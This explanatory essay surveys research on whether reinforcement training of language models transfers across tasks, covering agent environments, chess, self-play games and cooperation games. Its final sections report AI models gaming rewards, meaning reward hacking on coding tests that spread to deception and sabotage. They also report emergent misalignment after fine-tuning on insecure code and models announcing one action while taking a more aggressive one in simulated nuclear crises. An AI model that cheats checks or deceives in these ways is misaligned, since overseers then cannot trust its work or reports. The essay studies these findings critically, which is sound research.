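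Besides the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, they used an online shop (WebShop), a household simulator (ALFWorld) and a simulated science laboratory (SciWorld). In ALFWorld, the model might have to find two knives and put them in a drawer. SciWorld involves similar handling of objects but in longer procedures, such as finding out whether a substance conducts electricity. The model could hardly ever complete a SciWorld task at first, so the researchers gave it some supervised practice before starting the reinforcement. These are its success rates, with the environment it trained in shown in italics:

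| Success rate (%) | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| After training in ALFWorld | *82.5* | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| After training in WebShop | 17.0 | *67.0* | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| After training in Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | *49.8* | 13.0 |
| After training in SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | *38.2* |

Training greatly improved the model in the environment it was trained in, but all twelve scores in the other environments fell, so the best training environment here is the one that lowered those scores the least.

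By that standard, Sokoban prepared the model better for SciWorld's laboratory tasks (13.0%) than the household simulator ALFWorld did (10.0%). This is surprising because ALFWorld resembles SciWorld much more than Sokoban does. On a simple reading of Thorndike, tasks that share more elements should transfer better.

I would not put much weight on that comparison. When Liu and colleagues trained the model for twice as long in Sokoban, its Sokoban score rose by another 33 points and its SciWorld score dropped to 9.7%, about the same as after training in ALFWorld. They point out that Sokoban still ranked well overall because the WebShop score held up at 36.9%. Scores on other tasks also don't always fall. In a second set of experiments, without the supervised practice, Sokoban scores rose very slightly after training in ALFWorld or WebShop.

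### Rich descriptions and long plans

Liu and colleagues found two features that could predict which environments do less damage. The first is *state information richness*, the amount of information the model has to process at each step, which they measure by the average number of characters in the description of the current situation. The second is *planning complexity*, the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions. They measure this before further training, as the average number of steps the model takes, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps.

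| Environment | Characters per description | Average steps | Rank for preserving other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The two environments that rank highest have long descriptions and require long plans. WebShop has long descriptions but needs less planning, since the model mostly looks through products for a match. ALFWorld needs more steps but describes each situation briefly.

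With only four environments, many other pairs of features would fit the ranking just as well, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. The measures are also crude. A Sokoban grid in their example has just 36 squares, but its description is long because it lists every wall's coordinates and repeats the rules. Each failure counts as 50 steps, so an environment can seem to need long plans simply because the model is bad at it.

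The researchers then tested the effect of richer descriptions directly by adding irrelevant text to about half of the training attempts. In the household simulator, the model might read about a dirty spoon unrelated to its task. The online shop showed extra advertisements, and Sokoban descriptions mentioned unreachable objects outside the room. The goals, permitted actions and rewards stayed the same.

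Across both sets of experiments, training with the irrelevant text raised 11 of the 15 scores in unfamiliar environments compared with ordinary training, lowered three and left one unchanged. After training in WebShop, the ALFWorld score was 25.8% with the irrelevant text and 17.0% without it. But this was the only one of the 15 scores that ended up higher than before reinforcement learning. For the other 14, the irrelevant text at most made the drop smaller.

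This experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the name "information richness" suggests. The added text contained nothing useful, so the model was learning to ignore distractions, not to use rich information well. That could still help in any new environment. Planning complexity matters more for strategy, but nobody has yet done a similar experiment on it, because it is hard to make a task need longer plans without turning it into a different task.

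Writing out its reasoning before each action also seems to help a model cope with a new environment. Liu and colleagues repeated the ALFWorld experiment with this step removed from both training and testing. The model still reached 73.2% in ALFWorld, but its score in the online shop was 1.0% instead of 30.5%. In a few other combinations, removing the reasoning made no difference or helped.

An independent study found less damage but little transfer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models separately in each of five environments. The models gained between 15 and 79 points in the environment they trained in. Their average change across the other four ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 6.7.

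Some of the effects behind these averages are large and lopsided. Training in the online shop raised the larger model's score in BabyAI, a simple grid world, from 67.0 to 79.2, but training in BabyAI cut its score in the shop from 28.6 to 10.3. If both environments had trained the same general ability to plan, training in either one should have improved the score in the other.

Xi and colleagues got a better balance by mixing several environments, and such mixing may partly explain Surge AI's better results. Checking the result is useful in nearly all of the 27 kinds of office task, while a shortcut that works in one spreadsheet is of little use across them. People were also better at applying the fortress story after comparing it with a different story. But Surge AI's models were also far larger, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

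### Adding puzzles to mathematics

Adding puzzles to a model's mathematics training might make it a better planner. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of a small Qwen base model. One was trained only on mathematics, and two others were trained on the same amount of mathematics plus Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper.

For one of the two versions that played puzzles, the reward depended on the result of the whole game, while for the other, a solving program scored each move. In Sokoban, the program searched for the shortest solutions and gave +1 to any move that began one of them. Other legal moves earned 0, and illegal or unreadable ones earned −1. At each step, the model proposed four moves, and the game continued with one of the highest-scoring ones.

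None of the versions trained on household or shopping tasks, but the researchers tested them on both:

| Training | Household tasks completed (ALFWorld) | Shopping, partial credit out of 100 (WebShop) | Shopping, fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 8.3 | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | 11.6% | 21.8 | 0.5% |
| Mathematics and puzzles, reward for the result | 11.0% | 32.8 | 0.6% |
| Mathematics and puzzles, reward for each move | 16.1% | 42.0 | 1.3% |

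Training on mathematics alone seems to account for a large part of the improvement on household tasks. But the base model completed only 1.3% of them, perhaps because it had trouble giving its actions in a usable form, as the base model in Huan and colleagues' planning test probably did. Comparing the trained versions is therefore more informative. Adding puzzles with a reward for the result did not change the household score but raised the shopping score by 11 points. Rewarding each move added about 5 percentage points on household tasks and another 9 points on shopping.

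The gains are modest. Five points on the household test is about seven of its 134 tasks, and the models bought exactly the right item about 1% of the time or less, regardless of training. The models trained on puzzles also had more training overall, because the researchers added the puzzles to the mathematics instead of replacing some of it. The penalty for unreadable moves also teaches a model to respond in the required form, which helps with any interactive test.

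Still, the result suggests that a model learns more from long tasks when training rewards good individual steps. If training rewards only winning, a model that makes nine good moves and one fatal one is discouraged from making any of the ten. The method requires a program that can identify good moves, which is possible for Sudoku but not for running a company.

### Carrying out a goal and choosing one

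The Surge AI experiments give fairly good evidence that three habits of execution can carry over between different kinds of computer work: tracking requirements, checking work and protecting what already works. These habits depend partly on what a model tends to do, as well as on what it can do. The Qwen model could already run tests before its office training, but it ran them in only about a third of its attempts at programming tasks.

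The evidence on persistence is weaker. After training on coding tasks, Kimi's median number of steps fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. This suggests that Kimi became more efficient, but not necessarily more persistent. Its improvement on SWE-Marathon could reflect persistence, but it could equally come from making fewer mistakes.

None of these experiments tested whether a model had become better at deciding what to pursue. Each task came with a goal, and a program checked whether the model had achieved it. The models did have to work out smaller goals for themselves. In one office task, the original Qwen model calculated the share of clicks that led to a store visit by dividing clicks by visits, got rates above 100% and carried on. The trained model correctly divided visits by clicks. Working out what a request means is part of planning, but it is much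 easier when somebody has already decided what the result is for.

The models also had no opponents, since neither the programs they repaired nor the Sokoban boxes they moved worked against them. The closest they came to dealing with someone else was τ²-Bench, a customer-service test in which simulated customers share the agent's goal. The office training raised the Qwen model's score on it from 54.8% to 60.1%. But when Yuan and colleagues trained another model on airline and retail customers, rewarding only the result, its success rate with telecom customers fell from 20.2% to 13.5%.

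An agent that has learned to carry out tasks carefully would be useful in a negotiation. It would read the whole brief, remember its client's limits when conceding a detail, and check the final contract against both. But it would also need to judge what the other side will accept and whether a threat is a bluff, and repairing software gives it no practice at either.

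## Language models trained on games, and their play in unfamiliar ones

Unlike repairing software, games give a model practice against opponents, and a program can still check who won. Researchers have therefore trained language models on chess, poker and simple bargaining games, using much the same methods as for mathematics. If this training teaches general strategic reasoning, it should help in games the model has never played. If mathematics and code already teach such reasoning, a model trained on them should play unfamiliar games well without practice.

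### Teaching chess to small models

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train three small models on about 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. Each model was given the position and the legal moves, reasoned in writing and chose a move. One version of the training rewarded only the best move. In the other, the reward was a separate chess network's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. A move that left a 60% chance earned 0.6, so the model could learn from decent moves as well as the best ones.

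The graded reward generally worked better. With the all-or-nothing reward, two of the three models failed completely, probably because they found the best move so rarely that most groups of attempts scored all zeros, which gave GRPO no differences to learn from. Even the best versions levelled off at solving 25 to 30% of puzzles, compared with 60 to 80% for human experts. Having models first imitate 1,000 explanations by OpenAI's o3 made their reasoning more thorough but did not raise this ceiling.

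Hwang and colleagues blame the base models' limited knowledge of chess. When they gave models a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position, every model scored 0%. The instruction-trained versions picked the better of two moves 52 to 54% of the time, little better than chance. On this account, RLVR works in mathematics because base models were already trained on a great deal of it, and RLVR can't make up for knowledge the base models lack.

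The 0% score is harsh because a single error in chess notation counted as failure. Larger models know the rules well but may still play badly. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify a piece and list its legal moves. DeepSeek-R1 identified every piece, and 99% of the moves it listed were legal. Yet it solved only 8.4% of the paper's chess puzzles, compared with 55.6% for o3 and 74.6% for Maia-1100, a chess program that plays like an average human amateur. Ignorance of the rules therefore can't fully explain the poor play, though ignorance of tactics might.

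Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, first on discussions of chess, then on imitating reasoning from games between language models, and finally with reinforcement learning in which a chess engine evaluated its moves. The share of its moves that were among the three best in the position rose from 13.4% to 40.2%, compared with 14.8% for a player choosing legal moves at random.

The researchers then compared chess with mathematics and code as training for other tasks. In ZebraLogic, the model has to work out from clues who lives in which house.

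| Further training of Qwen3-8B | ZebraLogic | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 18.6% | 25.2% |
| Mathematics reinforcement | 28.0% | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| Chess examples, then chess reinforcement | 48.0% | 19.3% | 25.2% |
| Chess examples, then mathematics reinforcement | 42.4% | 19.7% | 25.2% |
| Chess examples, then mathematics and code reinforcement | 38.3% | 18.6% | 28.2% |

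Training on chess nearly doubled the model's score on logic puzzles, while training on mathematics alone added two points. But most of the gain remained when the model saw the chess examples and then practised mathematics instead of chess. Liu and colleagues noticed that the chess-trained model worked in more steps and checked its answers. They ran these tests with Qwen's long "thinking" mode switched off, so the training may partly have restored behaviour that the model already showed in that mode. The table can't show whether training on mathematics improves chess, because it includes no game scores.

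### One model on both sides of the board

Chess puzzles have a fixed solution, so the model never faces an opponent who adapts. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used *self-play*, in which one model plays both sides of a game, so its opponent improves as it does. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker with a three-card deck) and Simple Negotiation, in which players propose trades of goods such as wood and gold. Each side received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

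Some seats are better than others. In tic-tac-toe, for example, whoever moves first has an advantage. The training therefore keeps a running average for each seat in each game:

advantage = result − average result for that seat in that game

If the first player averages +0.3, a win from that seat, worth 1, gives an advantage of 0.7. The second player then averages −0.3, so a win from that seat gives an advantage of 1.3 and a larger training update. Without this correction for seat, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

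It raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the model had practised no mathematics problems. A copy trained to imitate a stronger model's play in 25,000 games reached 39.7%. Models that had already been trained beyond the base stage gained much less. An instruction-trained Llama model gained 2.0 points, and a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions gained 1.4.

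To explain the gains, Liu and colleagues had another model label the reasoning in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the trained model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. This might mean comparing folding with calling in poker, or trying *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on in an equation. The model looked for patterns in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions, and calculated expected values in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions.

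Such habits could plausibly carry over, but similar percentages don't prove it. Many mathematics problems call for separate cases, and a model could have learned to use them during pretraining. Stronger evidence would come from discouraging case analysis during game training and checking whether mathematics scores fall.

Self-play also helped more than practice against a fixed opponent. A model trained against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from never beating it to winning 62.5% of games, but gained less on other tests than the self-play model, probably because it had learned to exploit that opponent. The self-play model won 51 to 52% of games against a slightly earlier version of itself. SPIRAL takes this as a sign that the model kept learning, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against such a version.

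### Rewarding how a model wins

A rule of thumb such as "bet when you hold the king" wins at poker and is useless in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favour reasoning that might be useful elsewhere. They kept the three self-play games but had GPT-4 score the reasoning in each game:

adjusted advantage = game advantage × transferability + 0.2 × development

Transferability is scored from 0 to 1 and is high for reasoning that uses general ideas. Development is scored from −1 to 1 and is high if the reasoning deepens and adapts over the game. A win with an advantage of 0.7 gets a reinforcement of 0.9 if both scores are 1, but none if both are 0.

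This raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024, a gain of three problems out of 30. Feng and colleagues also ran the original self-play method with its official code. On the eight tests the SPIRAL team used, the base model averaged about 33%, compared with 38% after ordinary self-play and 43% with the adjusted reward. In their rerun, ordinary self-play therefore produced less than half of the 10.5-point gain the SPIRAL team had reported for it, while self-play with the adjusted reward roughly matched that gain.

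GPT-4's scoring instructions also listed expected values, probability distributions and step-by-step enumeration of possibilities as signs of good reasoning. The model therefore earned rewards for a mathematical style as well as for playing well, so its gains in mathematics are weaker evidence that games teach mathematics.

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, took the reasoning from a stronger player. They trained small networks to play four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. Before each move, a network searches possible continuations. A program then writes out the chosen move, a tempting alternative and the likely reply, and replays them to check that every step is legal.

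In the most successful version, the language model writes its own answer to a position without seeing this explanation. A frozen copy of the model sees the explanation, and training moves the first model's word probabilities towards the copy's. As a control, Molfetta and colleagues repeated the procedure with moves and brief explanations from a simple rule-following program that does no search.

| Model | Wins in unfamiliar games: before / rule program / search | Mathematics: before / rule program / search |
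|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15% / 35% / 45% | 24.1% / 33.9% / 36.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 45% / 45% / 55% | 48.3% / 51.0% / 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 53.7% / 55.8% / 62.7% | 74.9% / 74.9% / 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% / 50% / 50% | 19.5% / 19.3% / 19.2% |

The headline result is that Qwen3-4B-Base tripled its win rate in 15 games it was not trained on. But the rule program accounts for 20 of the 30 points gained in games and almost 10 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics. The base model also made a legal move only 65% of the time, so it could gain a lot by learning to give valid answers.

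Qwen3-8B with thinking on is the more convincing case. All its moves were legal before and after training, so format can't explain the rise in its win rate from 53.7% to 62.7%. This suggests that some skill carried over from one set of games to another, but the model's mathematics score hardly changed. The other three models' win rates are all multiples of five, probably because each is based on about 20 games, so a 10-point difference may be only two wins.

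### The model before training

Three of these teams started from Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on the same 500 mathematics problems. The scores they report differ much more before training than after.

| Study | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (SPIRAL) | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| Feng and colleagues | 65.8% | 76.0% |
| Molfetta and colleagues | 56.4% | 74.0% |

The starting scores span 17 points and the final ones only about four, so the lowest starting score rose the most, as it did on the ACPBench planning test. Yin and colleagues' copies of the same base model ended slightly higher, whether they were trained on mathematics or conversation, which suggests that many kinds of further training would lead to similar scores.

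The base model is an even worse yardstick for play. The SPIRAL team also tested the ordinary instruction-trained version of the model, with all versions playing against Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Win rate | Base model | Ordinary instruction-trained version | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three training games, average | 18.2% | 49.1% | 47.1% |
| Simple Negotiation alone | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
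| Three unfamiliar games, average | 19.2% | 66.1% | 71.8% |
| Pig Dice alone (unfamiliar) | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

Self-play added more than 50 points in unfamiliar games compared with the base model, but only about six compared with the instruction-trained version. The model that had practised negotiation did 13 points worse at it than the version that had not. The base model was probably failing to give valid moves, since it won less often at tic-tac-toe and poker than a player choosing moves at random, and almost never won at Pig Dice, a simple game of deciding when to stop rolling.

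Six points would still be a useful gain, and Feng and colleagues report a further improvement in the same three games. But they played only ten matches of each game, so the 20-point gains at Snake and Pig Dice each amount to about two matches.

### From mathematics and code to games

Most of these researchers trained models on games and tested them on mathematics, because they wanted new ways to improve reasoning and mathematics tests are easy to run. The reverse question, whether training on mathematics produces strategists, may have a different answer. Someone who learns to work through each possibility in poker can do the same in algebra, but algebra doesn't teach them to guess what another player is holding.

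Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, come closer to a fair comparison. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the same method, one on 100 different game tasks, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. All three then answered 3,100 questions from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
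| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Training on mathematics helped nearly as much as training on games, and training on programming helped about half as much as mathematics. Games helped by 1.2 points more than mathematics, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0 that does not account for differences between training runs. The game tasks may also have been more varied, since a game can generate new levels, whereas the model would have trained on each of the 100 mathematics problems about 32 times (32 groups of attempts per update for 100 updates).

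The puzzles require a direct answer and the training games have a single player, so none of this involves an opponent. The changes on separate tests of competition mathematics and software repair were inconclusive.

*ChessArena* offers an informal before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as its chat model V3, but with much more reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. R1 solved 8.4% of the chess puzzles and V3 solved 3.3%. When asked for a piece's legal moves, R1 found 98% of them and V3 found 75%. The difference in games was small. Among 37 entries in the full ranking, R1 came 19th, V3's best entry 22nd and the random player 24th. Even these gains can't be credited entirely to mathematics and code, because Liu and colleagues gave R1 four times as much room to reason and its training differed from V3's in other ways.

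Specialising in code did not visibly help. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, a programming model, was rated 1009, far below the random player's 1524. That rating mostly reflects invalid answers, since 28 of its 31 losses were forfeits. When shown the legal moves, it gave a legal answer 59.3% of the time and one of the three best moves 8.5% of the time. Even when its answer was legal, then, it was among the best three about 14% of the time, the same as for random play.

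An older result points the other way. GTBench, a 2024 paper that introduced a set of ten strategic games for language models, reported that pretraining on code greatly helped strategic reasoning. It compared finished models that differed in more than their exposure to code, and those models are now several generations old.

### Games without a story

A model may play a famous game well because it has read the solution. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by generating tables of random payoffs with no names or story. In each game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the model must give the probability with which each player should choose each option.

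The researchers score a pair of strategies by its *exploitability*, which measures how much the players could gain by changing their plans. For the penalty kick, the formula is:

exploitability = (kicker's best score against the goalkeeper's plan − kicker's score if the goalkeeper responds best to the kicker's plan) ÷ (2 × difference between highest and lowest payoffs)

Perfect plans have an exploitability of 0, and anything below 0.10 counts as a success. In the earlier example, the chance of scoring ranges from 50% to 90%. If both players choose sides by tossing a coin, the kicker could score 80% of the time by always shooting right instead, and the goalkeeper could hold the rate to 70% by always diving left. The exploitability is (80 − 70) ÷ (2 × 40) = 0.125, so these plans narrowly fail.

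Qwen3.5-9B answered textbook games perfectly. On anonymous games, even when counting the best of four attempts, it solved only 34% of those with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. A crude rule of always picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad solved 72% of the two-option games. Showing the model three solved examples made it perform worse.

Solving a two-option game takes only school algebra, and Alibaba trains its Qwen models extensively on mathematics. The low scores therefore suggest that a model can know the algebra without using it here. The strict answer format may explain some of the failures. A larger Qwen model produced a valid answer only 8% of the time.

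Direct practice helped much more. After training on solved games with two and three options, the model solved 61% of five-option games and 32% of seven-option games. A model trained without solutions, with exploitability as the reward, solved 37% of five-option games, but the three runs ranged from 14% to 58%. This is near transfer, since the larger games have the same rules. The model trained on solutions could solve a three-option game that Nie and colleagues had padded to 12 options with clearly inferior choices, but it solved only about 7% of genuine 12-option games.

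### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 gives the model neither the rules nor the goal of a game. The model has to try actions, see what changes and work out what counts as winning. This tests exploration and planning in an unfamiliar setting better than chess does, but it provides little evidence of whether a model can outwit another player.

A high score would show that a model can cope with such games, but not how it learned to. Developers seldom disclose how much mathematics, code or game practice they used to train leading models. A new model might do better because it was trained on proofs, because it was trained on similar games, or because it is larger and reasons for longer.

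The same problem affects results from Craftax, a survival game with nine floors, on which Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested several OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.8% of the maximum reward at its highest reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% in its only attempt. Both had a memory system that also supplied guidance for each floor. The amount of reasoning and the form of the display also affected scores. In an earlier comparison at lower effort, Sol scored 11.4% when it saw the game as a grid of symbols and 0.3% when it read the game's original text descriptions. Astra appears to be much better at the game, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether training on mathematics or code is the reason.

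## Cooperation, deception and cheating after narrow training

In chess, poker and Craftax, the game sets the goal, so a model's score is weak evidence of whether it would keep what it could share, mislead a partner or cheat on a test when it was free to do otherwise. Those choices depend on the model's dispositions, which training could change without making it any better at strategy.

### Keeping or sharing 100 points

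Economists use the *public goods game* to study cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave models a version with four players, who each start with 100 points. Without knowing what the others will do, each player either keeps the points or puts them into a group project. The project doubles the points and splits them equally among all four players, so a player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50 from that contribution.

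| Other players who contribute | Your points if you contribute | Your points if you keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the points always earns a player 50 more. But if all four players reason this way, they end up with 100 each, when they could have had 200.

Li and Shirado compared models that answer immediately with counterparts from the same company that reason at length first. Each model played 100 times. The models also played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to give the other 100 points, which are doubled when given, and a dictator game, in which the model decides how much of its 100 points to give a partner who has none.

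| Without → with long reasoning | Contributed in the public goods game | Gave in the prisoner's dilemma | Average share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |

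The reasoning version was less generous in every comparison. Training on mathematics and code may have made it more selfish, but the difference may also come from how much each version writes before it answers. GPT-4o took about 2 seconds per decision and o1 about 26. Li and Shirado also had to assume that the models in each pair shared their basic training, because the companies don't publish enough detail to check.

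Longer reasoning can reduce cooperation without any new training. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. Claude is the only model in the table tested with reasoning both on and off, and its rate was only six points lower with reasoning on.

GPT-4o wrote its own lists of steps, one of which ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest", although the instructions had not specified a best strategy. It may have treated the game as an exercise in game theory, where the textbook answer is to keep the points. If so, the extra steps changed how the model interpreted the task rather than making it greedy.

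Li and Shirado also wonder whether today's models have inherited a zero-sum approach from poker programs, where some reasoning techniques originated. Their experiments don't test this, and mathematics problems aren't zero-sum.

Selfish play reduced group earnings over repeated rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. (These figures seem to count only the gains from the project, which could be at most 4,000 for a group.) In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but GPT-4o then contributed less and less. A player that thought one round further ahead might have anticipated this, although players were told only that future interactions were uncertain.

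### Seven players and a choice of institutions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. The project multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally, so with all seven players in one group, each token returned 1.6 ÷ 7 = 0.23 tokens to its contributor. Before each round, players chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without this option.

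| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices to give 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The five reasoning entries are at the bottom. People who played the game this one was modelled on contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about the same as Llama.

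This study is weaker evidence about training than the first because it includes no matched reasoning versions of Llama and the others. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. In the three o3-mini rows, the model contributed more on average at higher reasoning effort, which counts against the theory that reasoning makes models less cooperative.

A model's cooperation in one game is a poor guide to its cooperation in another, so these numbers are weak evidence about its character. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's games, but in the second game it gave 14.3 of its 20 tokens and never free-rode. The second game had repeated rounds and a way to reward generous players, and either could explain the difference. The centipede game similarly produced opposite results in Spain and the United States.

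### Simulated nuclear crises

Deception takes more planning than keeping 100 points, because the deceiver has to consider what the other side will believe. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) looked for deception in 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, publicly announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000.

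Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at the lowest levels of conflict. In the middle of the scale, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adapt to it. The models wrote at length about what their opponents believed and often predicted their moves well. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average.

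GPT-5.2 was restrained in those games and lost all of them. When the scenario had a deadline, it won 75% of its games. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted another conventional attack on the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign. Payne leaves open whether it had planned to exploit its reputation for restraint or changed its behaviour because defeat was near.

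These records show that current models can bluff and can reason about an adversary's beliefs, but they are weaker evidence of how inclined models are to do so. Models had to give an announcement and an action separately, which made bluffing easy. The briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so a model that called its unpredictable reputation an asset was partly following its assigned role. In some scenarios, a leader was also urged to seize an opportunity that might not return. Still, the set-up did not require models to refuse every compromise, and in 21 games none of them chose any of the eight available concessions, even the smallest.

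Payne's results can't be traced to any particular kind of training, because all three models had completed their developers' full training and the study included no version trained without mathematics and code. Payne thinks the models' strategic reasoning probably comes from the human writing in their training data, including the literature on strategy. He also suspects that training on human preferences made GPT-5.2 restrained, but concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

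### Insecure code and unrelated conversations

Fine-tuning experiments can do better, because researchers know exactly what they added. The best-known result is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by another team, describes how Betley's group fine-tuned well-behaved models on examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws. As expected, the models then wrote insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba.

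Two control conditions help narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so practice at programming was not responsible. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that somebody had requested as teaching material did not change in this way either, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole explanation. The change depended on supplying flawed code to someone who seemed to want ordinary help.

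A rough calculation shows why that could spread. Suppose a model has two general ways of responding, one helpful and one harmful, and uses the harmful one 1% of the time. Training makes the examples it sees more probable, and one way to do that is to strengthen whichever way of responding would produce them. Bayes' rule gives a measure of how strongly an example points to the harmful way:

share due to the harmful way = (0.01 × chance that the harmful way produces the example) ÷ (total chance of the example)

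| Training example | Chance under the helpful way | Chance under the harmful way | Share due to the harmful way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 99% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Insecure code for a lesson on security | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Insecure code for an ordinary request | 1% | 50% | 34% |

The numbers are invented, and a real model doesn't have two neatly separate personalities, but the pattern matches the three conditions. Almost any assistant would write secure code, so training on it gives a model little information about how to behave elsewhere. Few well-meaning assistants would answer an innocent request with flawed code, and the easiest way for training to make that answer probable may be to make the model less well-meaning in general.

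Another reason to expect a disposition to transfer further than a skill is that a disposition only selects among things the model can already do, while a skill such as pricing a contract depends on knowledge that an algebra problem doesn't contain. Suppose a model would succeed in 90% of its attempts to mislead customers but tries in only 1% of conversations, so it misleads 0.9% of customers. If training raises the share of attempts to 30%, it misleads 27% of them without having learned anything new about deception. Being more willing to try wouldn't help a model that already tries its best at every negotiation and fails for lack of knowledge. The children in Bangladesh, who took more risks after chess lessons but did not become reliably better at most school subjects, may be a human example of this.

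This argument is plausible but untested, since none of these experiments measured how far a skill and a disposition each spread from the same training. It also doesn't imply that every disposition spreads. The models trained on secure code presumably became more inclined to write secure code, but their other behavior didn't change dramatically.

### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

Betley's group chose the bad examples by hand, but in reinforcement learning a model can produce its own. If it writes a program that passes the tests without doing what the developer wanted, the checker still rewards it, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

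Anthropic studied the consequences in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. After the model learned to trick its reward system, it also began to deceive and sabotage. According to the headline, strict instructions not to cheat made this more likely. This fits the calculation above, because a model that earns rewards by cheating after being told not to is practising disobedience as well as cheating.

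Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour. In four experiments with supervised fine-tuning, models trained this way learned less of that behaviour and developed the wanted abilities almost as well. Cheating on request is compatible with being a helpful assistant, as is writing insecure code for a lesson. A model can still cheat during training, but the method limits what else it learns from doing so.

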